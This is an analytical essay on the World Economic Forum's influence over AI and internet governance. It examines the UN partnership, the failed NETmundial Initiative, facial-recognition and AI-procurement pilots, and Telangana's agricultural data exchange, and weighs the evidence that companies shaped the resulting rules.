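On 13 June 2019 the Forum and the UN signed a "strategic partnership framework" to speed up work on the UN's development goals. The text, which Gleckman reproduces, covers six areas. The closest to AI is "digital cooperation", under which the two organisations would promote analysis, dialogue and standards for digital governance. The practical commitments are modest. The Forum would invite the Secretary-General to give a keynote speech at Davos, other UN leaders would attend its regional meetings, and the leaders of both organisations would review the partnership once a year. The framework is not legally binding, and each side pays its own costs.

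An open letter published by the Transnational Institute called on UN Secretary-General António Guterres to end the agreement. It described the partnership as "a form of corporate capture" and warned that corporate leaders would become "whisper advisors" to the heads of UN departments. Baby Milk Action's *Hundreds of civil society organizations worldwide denounce World Economic Forum's takeover* counted 240 organisations and 40 international networks backing the letter. The group, which campaigns on the marketing of infant formula, later put the number of organisations at more than 400. The letter raises concerns about agribusiness, oil and gas, drug, mining and arms companies, but does not mention AI or technology firms.

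The agreement gives companies no right to advise UN departments. The warning about "whisper advisors" is a prediction about the effects of closer contact, and the letter gives no example of this happening under the partnership. The objection to the procedure is stronger. According to Gleckman, the UN never submitted the agreement to the General Assembly or published it, while the Forum posted a version that nobody could download and removed it within a week. Gleckman had to transcribe it. Member states would probably have accepted an agreement this mild, so it is harder to see why they were not given the chance to debate it.

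The signatories wanted public consultations on the UN's future with workers, peasants, indigenous peoples, scholars and others. Someone would also have to decide who speaks for each of these groups. So the dispute is partly about whether companies should take part, and much less about whether governments should decide alone.

The relationship continued after the letter. In January 2025 Guterres spoke at Davos about AI and other subjects, then held a discussion with Børge Brende, the Forum's president at the time, according to the United Nations' *Activities of Secretary-General in Switzerland, 20-24 January*.

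### The NETmundial Initiative

The Forum had already tried and failed to help build a governance body for the internet. In April 2014, after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the United States, nearly 1,500 people from 97 countries met in São Paulo to discuss how to govern the internet. The meeting, called NETmundial, agreed on a set of principles. That November the Forum, ICANN (which runs the domain name system) and Brazil's internet steering committee launched the NETmundial Initiative to put them into practice. ICANN argued in the World Economic Forum's *How can we safeguard the future of the internet?* that a broader initiative "with an emphasis on action" would let ICANN share its leadership role.

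The three organisers planned a 25-member council with permanent seats for themselves. They offered two more permanent seats, one to the internet's main technical organisations and one to the Internet Governance Forum, a UN discussion body. Critics compared the arrangement to the UN Security Council.

Ten days after the launch, the Internet Society (2014), a non-profit that supports the development of the internet, refused to take part or endorse the council. Its trustees were concerned that the way the initiative was being set up did not fit their principles, including openness, transparency, accountability and working from the bottom up. The Internet Architecture Board, which oversees technical standards, also refused, as CircleID (2014) reported.

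The organisers gave up their permanent seats on 1 December. By then they had received only 17 applications for the council's 20 places and three proposals for it to consider, according to The Register's *ICANN and co U-turn on permanent seats for 'net 'UN Security Council'* (2014). The council eventually met, but it never won over the bodies that had refused. At a meeting in Madrid in February 2016, the American official Larry Strickling complained that some members had wanted to keep the session closed, and asked why they should persist if nobody wanted the initiative. Domain Mondo (2016) collected these remarks from an attendee's posts. The founders' support ended on 30 June 2016, and the initiative closed soon afterwards.

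The organisations that defeated the project objected to its version of multistakeholder governance, not to the idea itself, and the Internet Society included "multi-stakeholder" in its own list of principles. In the version they opposed, the founders designed the body, reserved places for themselves and then invited everyone else, which is close to what Gleckman describes. The Register considered ICANN's chief executive the main driver of the project, so the Forum does not deserve all the blame, but it was one of the three organisations that would have had a permanent seat.

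The episode can also be read as reassuring, because a body that lacked consent could not govern anything, but I doubt the same would hold for AI. The new body failed because long-established internet institutions refused to support it. AI has no equivalent of the Internet Society, and if every civil society group left the Forum's AI alliance, the alliance could carry on with its companies and ministers.

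### Are governments losing control of the rules?

Gleckman's largest fear is that multistakeholder groups will replace intergovernmental rule-making altogether. Guterres's 2021 report, *Our Common Agenda*, gave this fear some support. It proposed nine new multistakeholder activities and, by Gleckman's reading, no new intergovernmental negotiations on pressing global topics. One of the nine was a "multi-stakeholder Summit of the Future", which Guterres wanted to hold in 2023.

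The leaders of the Group of 77 and China objected, telling Guterres that the General Assembly should lead any planning for the UN's future. The UN then began to call the summit a multilateral event and moved it to September 2024. Before it took place, an open letter from opponents of multistakeholderism, CETIM's *Beware the Corporate Multistakeholder Strategy in Civil Society Clothing*, said that states had "definitively rejected" such ideas during the preparations, though it warned that a UN conference in Nairobi was trying to revive them.

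At the summit, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement they had negotiated among themselves that includes commitments on AI. In the same month, the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. Companies lobbied on many of these rules and may have weakened them, but governments ran the negotiations and made the decisions.

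States have sometimes chosen to share control. In 2015 all 193 members of the UN supported the multistakeholder model for the internet (CircleID, 2016). Gleckman thinks other technologies should not follow the precedent of internet governance, where in part of the system governments have only an advisory role. That arrangement would be hard to copy in AI anyway. ICANN has power because everyone online depends on one shared system of names and addresses, and AI has no such system for a private body to run.

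A more likely danger is that governments do nothing and voluntary frameworks take the place of laws. Many countries have no AI law and few officials who could write one. Their ministries may have no detailed proposal other than a toolkit from the Forum, which they can adopt without a vote in parliament.

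## Have the Forum's AI pilots changed the rules in industry's favour?

Ministries adopt the Forum's toolkits, but adopting a proposal that companies helped write does not prove that the companies changed government policy. The government may already have wanted the same thing, or it may have cut the parts that favoured the companies. The pilots in facial recognition, government purchasing and farming are good tests of whether the rules changed in industry's favour, because the Forum has published a fair amount about who did what.

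### Facial recognition at the airport

The Forum began a project on facial recognition in April 2019, starting with "flow management", which means using a face in place of a ticket to board a plane or enter a concert. The first working group included two possible buyers (the Paris airport operator and the French railway SNCF) and four suppliers (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, IDEMIA and IN Groupe). French members of parliament, academics, civil society groups and the French certification body AFNOR Certification also took part, according to the Forum's *Responsible Limits on Facial Recognition* (2020). The Japanese government and NEC, which makes facial recognition systems, joined later.

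One of the paper's five lead authors was NEC's senior manager for global AI business development, and another worked for AFNOR. The other three came from the Forum and the French and Japanese governments. Of the 34 people thanked for comments, seven worked for SNCF and only one clearly came from a civil society group, the Future of Privacy Forum. Nobody from Amazon or Microsoft appears in the credits, although both companies were in the original group.

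The framework has four steps. The group wrote principles, which include consent and a reasonable alternative for every passenger, and then best practices for designers. An airport answers a questionnaire about its own system, and an outside body then audits it.

Narita Airport, near Tokyo, spent six weeks testing the questionnaire on a boarding system supplied by NEC. When asked what alternatives to facial recognition it had considered, the airport listed fingerprint and iris scanning, but not staff checking boarding passes. It also suggested that it had less need for an outside audit because its own processes were robust enough. The Forum published this suggestion but kept the audit.

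AFNOR proposed auditing how an airport manages its facial recognition system rather than the algorithm, partly because nobody had agreed how accurate or fair such an algorithm must be. That is a legitimate reason, but it means an airport could pass without an auditor testing the algorithm. The airport would pay for the audit, and AFNOR, which designed it, would be the first to sell it. An airport that failed badly would lose its certificate and have to stop advertising it.

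The Forum asked for a law, though its scheme may look like a way to avoid one. If the pilot succeeded, the Forum wanted governments to make certification compulsory, and it described how a law could shut down a system that failed. But the audit may never have been tested. The Forum was still inviting volunteers to test it in December 2020, and later gave that same month as the end of the airport project.

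### Mild rules or bans?

At the launch, the World Economic Forum (2020) said policy-makers had "predominantly focused on banning" facial recognition. By its own account, most of those bans applied to city agencies, and Portland, Oregon, was the exception because it also banned private use in public spaces. Most of the argument was about uses other than boarding gates. According to Biometric Update's *World Economic Forum, EU push for human-centered AI regulatory framework*, privacy activists wanted a complete ban, while the Forum offered design standards and audits.

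Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate researcher in AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, explained why critics distrust such offers in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019). Ochigame distinguishes three ways to treat a controversial technology:

- No legal rules: companies follow voluntary principles.
- Mild rules: the law encourages or requires technical adjustments, such as tests for bias, that do little harm to profits.
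- Restrictive rules: the law curbs the technology or bans it.

Technology companies tend to support voluntary principles or mild rules and to oppose restrictions. Large firms may even prefer a mild law to none, since they can afford compliance specialists more easily than small firms can. A long discussion of how to use facial recognition responsibly can therefore help companies, whatever it concludes, if it replaces discussion of whether to use the technology at all.

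Ochigame's evidence is about the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016, so it applies to the Forum only by analogy. In 2018 the Partnership drafted a statement on software that scores defendants to help decide whether to jail them before trial. Ochigame and several colleagues opposed such software altogether, but the draft set out minimum requirements for using it. After they objected, the Partnership's staff added that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing.

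Compulsory certification for boarding gates is a mild rule in Ochigame's sense, and Narita's short list of alternatives suggests how easily the question of whether to use the technology is left out. But a mild rule may be the right one for a service that passengers can decline. A city can ban its police from scanning crowds and still let people use facial recognition to board a plane. A rule's effect on profits doesn't show how well it would serve passengers.

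### The police pilot and the EU's AI Act

The Forum moved on to policing in November 2020, working with INTERPOL, the Dutch police and UNICRI, a United Nations institute on crime and justice. The Forum's *Law Enforcement Agencies Develop Best Practices for Using Facial Recognition* (2021) called their 2021 draft "the most comprehensive policy response" to the risks of facial recognition. Biometric Update's *New facial recognition ethics tool being tested in the Netherlands* pointed out that the draft was a set of proposed principles and a self-assessment tool, not a standard.

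The Dutch police were due to test the World Economic Forum's facial recognition framework, and in 2022 six forces from five countries did so. The revised version, *A Policy Framework for Responsible Limits on Facial Recognition* (2022), says that the partners' approach works in practice. But the partners had asked the forces for comments on the framework, and deliberately not asked whether they complied with it. The pilot is evidence that police officers can use the framework's questionnaire, but it doesn't show whether the questionnaire prevents wrongful arrests.

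Companies had a smaller part here. Their representatives were among the 64 people consulted, but no company was among the four organisations that drafted the principles. Police influence would be a fairer complaint, since two of the four drafters use facial recognition. Another drafter was a UN body, and its advice to governments was rather different from that of the UN's human rights office, which was repeating calls for a moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public spaces.

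The European Union went further than the Forum. Its AI Act bans the police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, with exceptions. Félix Tréguer, of the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net, writes in *In France, the eternal return of facial recognition* that these cover terrorist threats and the search for suspects in a range of offences that carry more than four years in prison. He thinks they undermine the ban. Even so, the ban is binding law, while the Forum's framework leaves each police force to assess itself. The ban doesn't cover an airline's boarding gate, so there is little conflict between the Act and the Forum's proposal on that subject.

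Two members of the European Parliament had commented on the airport framework, but the EU still chose a ban for the police. The Forum's work failed to prevent restrictive rules in Europe, if that was its aim.

Tréguer, citing an investigation by the French outlet Disclose, blames the French government for weakening the ban by pressing other member states to spare the police. France was also a main partner in the Forum's airport project, and two French forces tested the police questionnaire. This overlap suggests that the Forum may have played a part, but Tréguer doesn't mention it and traces public money for the French facial recognition industry back to the early 2010s. In 2019 France's digital minister openly called for experiments "so that our manufacturers can make progress", so the government didn't need the Forum to tell it what industry wanted.

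### Buying AI for government

The UK case can be checked more closely because the Forum and the British government each published a version of the guidelines for officials who buy AI systems, in June 2020, and the two texts can be compared. The Forum, the UK's Office for AI, Salesforce and the consultancy Deloitte had introduced the guidelines in September 2019 after about ten months of work, according to VentureBeat's *U.K., Salesforce, and World Economic Forum debut AI procurement guidelines for governments* (2019).

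Companies helped write the Forum's version, *AI Procurement in a Box* (2020). One of the five lead authors was on secondment from Deloitte Canada's AI practice, another was a government affairs director at Splunk, a data software company, and a third was on secondment from the Office for AI. Salesforce supplied a fellow, and the contributors included Google Cloud's head of AI policy. All these companies had products or services to sell to the officials who would read the guidelines.

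The Forum openly argued that sensible guidelines could overcome governments' reluctance to buy AI and "actually open new markets for companies". In *Guidelines for AI procurement in government*, Deloitte likewise expected such guidelines to "accelerate AI adoption in the public sector".

The official text, the UK government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020), credits the Forum's project with starting the work and covers much the same ground. Both versions tell officials to describe a problem instead of specifying a product, to consider solutions without AI, to assess risks before buying and to keep testing a system afterwards. Where they differ, the corporate contributors don't always come out ahead:

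| Subject | The Forum's version | The UK government's version |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Require open licensing terms | Good practice "could involve" royalty-free licences |
| Data | Aim for contractual ownership | No equivalent advice |
| Maintenance without the supplier | Ensure that the system can be reverse-engineered | Choose explainable systems that other suppliers can build on |
| Talking to suppliers before a tender | Suppliers can suggest criteria for judging bids | No supplier may gain a preferential advantage |
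| Company examples | Three from Google, one from Deloitte | None from either |

On licensing, data and maintenance, the Forum's toolkit, which companies helped to write, is tougher on suppliers than the government's text. Its advice on early contact is more favourable to them, although the Forum also tells officials to advertise such contact widely and open it to everyone interested. The government left out the toolkit's Google and Deloitte examples but refers readers to the toolkit for more detail.

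A government therefore adopted a policy that grew out of a Forum project to which companies contributed directly. There is much less evidence that the companies changed the policy. The British government already wanted its departments to use more AI, and one of its officials was a lead author of the Forum's version. It is about as accurate to say that the Office for AI used the Forum to spread British policy abroad. The Forum planned trials in the United Arab Emirates and Colombia as well as Britain, and it included the guidelines in its submission to the US standards agency NIST on managing AI risks.

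### Chilli farmers and their data

The Telangana pilot was mainly a farming project, but it also produced a data policy. The Forum's Indian centre designed a partnership in which the state government would help agricultural technology companies reach small farmers. Telangana's agriculture department led the first trial, which began with chilli growers in Khammam district in 2022. The Gates Foundation paid Digital Green, a non-profit, to run it with three companies that provided soil tests, quality tests and an online market.

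More than 7,000 farmers enrolled. Those who sold through the project earned 1,870 rupees (about $23) more per 100 kg of chillies than through traditional channels, according to the World Economic Forum's *Scaling Agritech at the Last Mile* (2023). The figure comes from the project's own early sales data, and apart from the production team, all the credited contributors worked for the Forum or Digital Green. The Forum doesn't say whether the farmers who used the new market were already growing better chillies.

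The World Economic Forum's *AI for agriculture* later made larger claims. It reports that yields rose by 21%, prices by 8%, and incomes by about $800 an acre per crop cycle, "effectively doubling" earnings. This is possible, because a 21% larger crop sold at an 8% higher price brings in about 31% more money, which would double a farmer's profit if costs had been taking roughly 70% of revenue, and chilli is expensive to grow. But the Forum does not say who measured these changes or what it compared the farmers with. Chilli harvests depend heavily on weather and pests, so a good season could account for part of the gain.

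The data policy matters more for the charge against the Forum. The Forum helped Telangana develop an agricultural data exchange, through which government and companies could share data, and drafted the framework for managing it. The Forum reasoned from the companies' needs. They were paying to collect 15 to 20 data sets, some of which the state already held, and sharing these would cut their costs. The Forum also wanted governments to give companies access to warehouses and local staff, possibly at a subsidised rate. It later credited the state with creating the exchange and the framework.

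Of the three cases, this is the best evidence that a Forum design gave companies something valuable from a government. Whether farmers lost out depends on what data the companies received, whether farmers agreed, and what the companies could do with the data afterwards. The Forum says farmers' interests need protection, and Digital Green built an app meant to let farmers control their data, but neither is a substitute for enforceable terms of access.

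GRAIN, a non-profit that supports small farmers, fears that companies will use farm data to squeeze farmers on prices, steer them towards particular seeds and pesticides, or even take their land. Its article on India does not mention the Forum, Telangana or the chilli project, and focuses on Microsoft, Amazon and Bayer, none of which was a partner in the project. But GRAIN also argues that Indian start-ups feed their data into Microsoft's cloud. If so, that is a reason to ask where the project's three companies keep their data.

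The state itself was in charge in Telangana, so one objection in the article doesn't apply there. Kavitha Kuruganti, an Indian farm campaigner, complains that national bodies sign deals with technology companies although the constitution makes agriculture a matter for the states.

### What would have happened without the Forum?

GRAIN's examples also show that the largest companies have little need for the Forum. In 2021 Microsoft agreed directly with India's central government to run a pilot in 100 villages, combining farmers' personal records with agricultural data. Amazon made its own agreements with the national agricultural research council. In Washington state, Microsoft lobbied for facial recognition rules milder than a ban, and the state became the first in the US to pass a law limiting government use of the technology.

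The most direct way for companies to influence the rules is to meet a head of government. In September 2026 AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, without going through a Forum pilot. Reuters reported that by early December six companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

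The Forum's 2026 impact report on its network of centres presents their projects as successes. It is good evidence that the centres were active, but impact reports like this rarely show what governments would have done anyway. Serbia's IT office, for example, might have built the electronic sick-leave system without the Forum. It is also unclear what difference the new AI centres in London, Paris and Abu Dhabi make, because large AI companies can already reach the governments there.

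The Forum probably makes more difference to smaller companies and to governments with fewer officials. A soil-testing start-up cannot negotiate with a state government the way Microsoft can, and the Telangana partnership gave it access. The Forum also carries proposals between countries. Its Indian centre is passing on lessons from the chilli project to centres in Colombia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. A ministry there might copy the data-sharing rules without hearing the arguments over them in India, and companies would then benefit from a policy they never had to lobby for.
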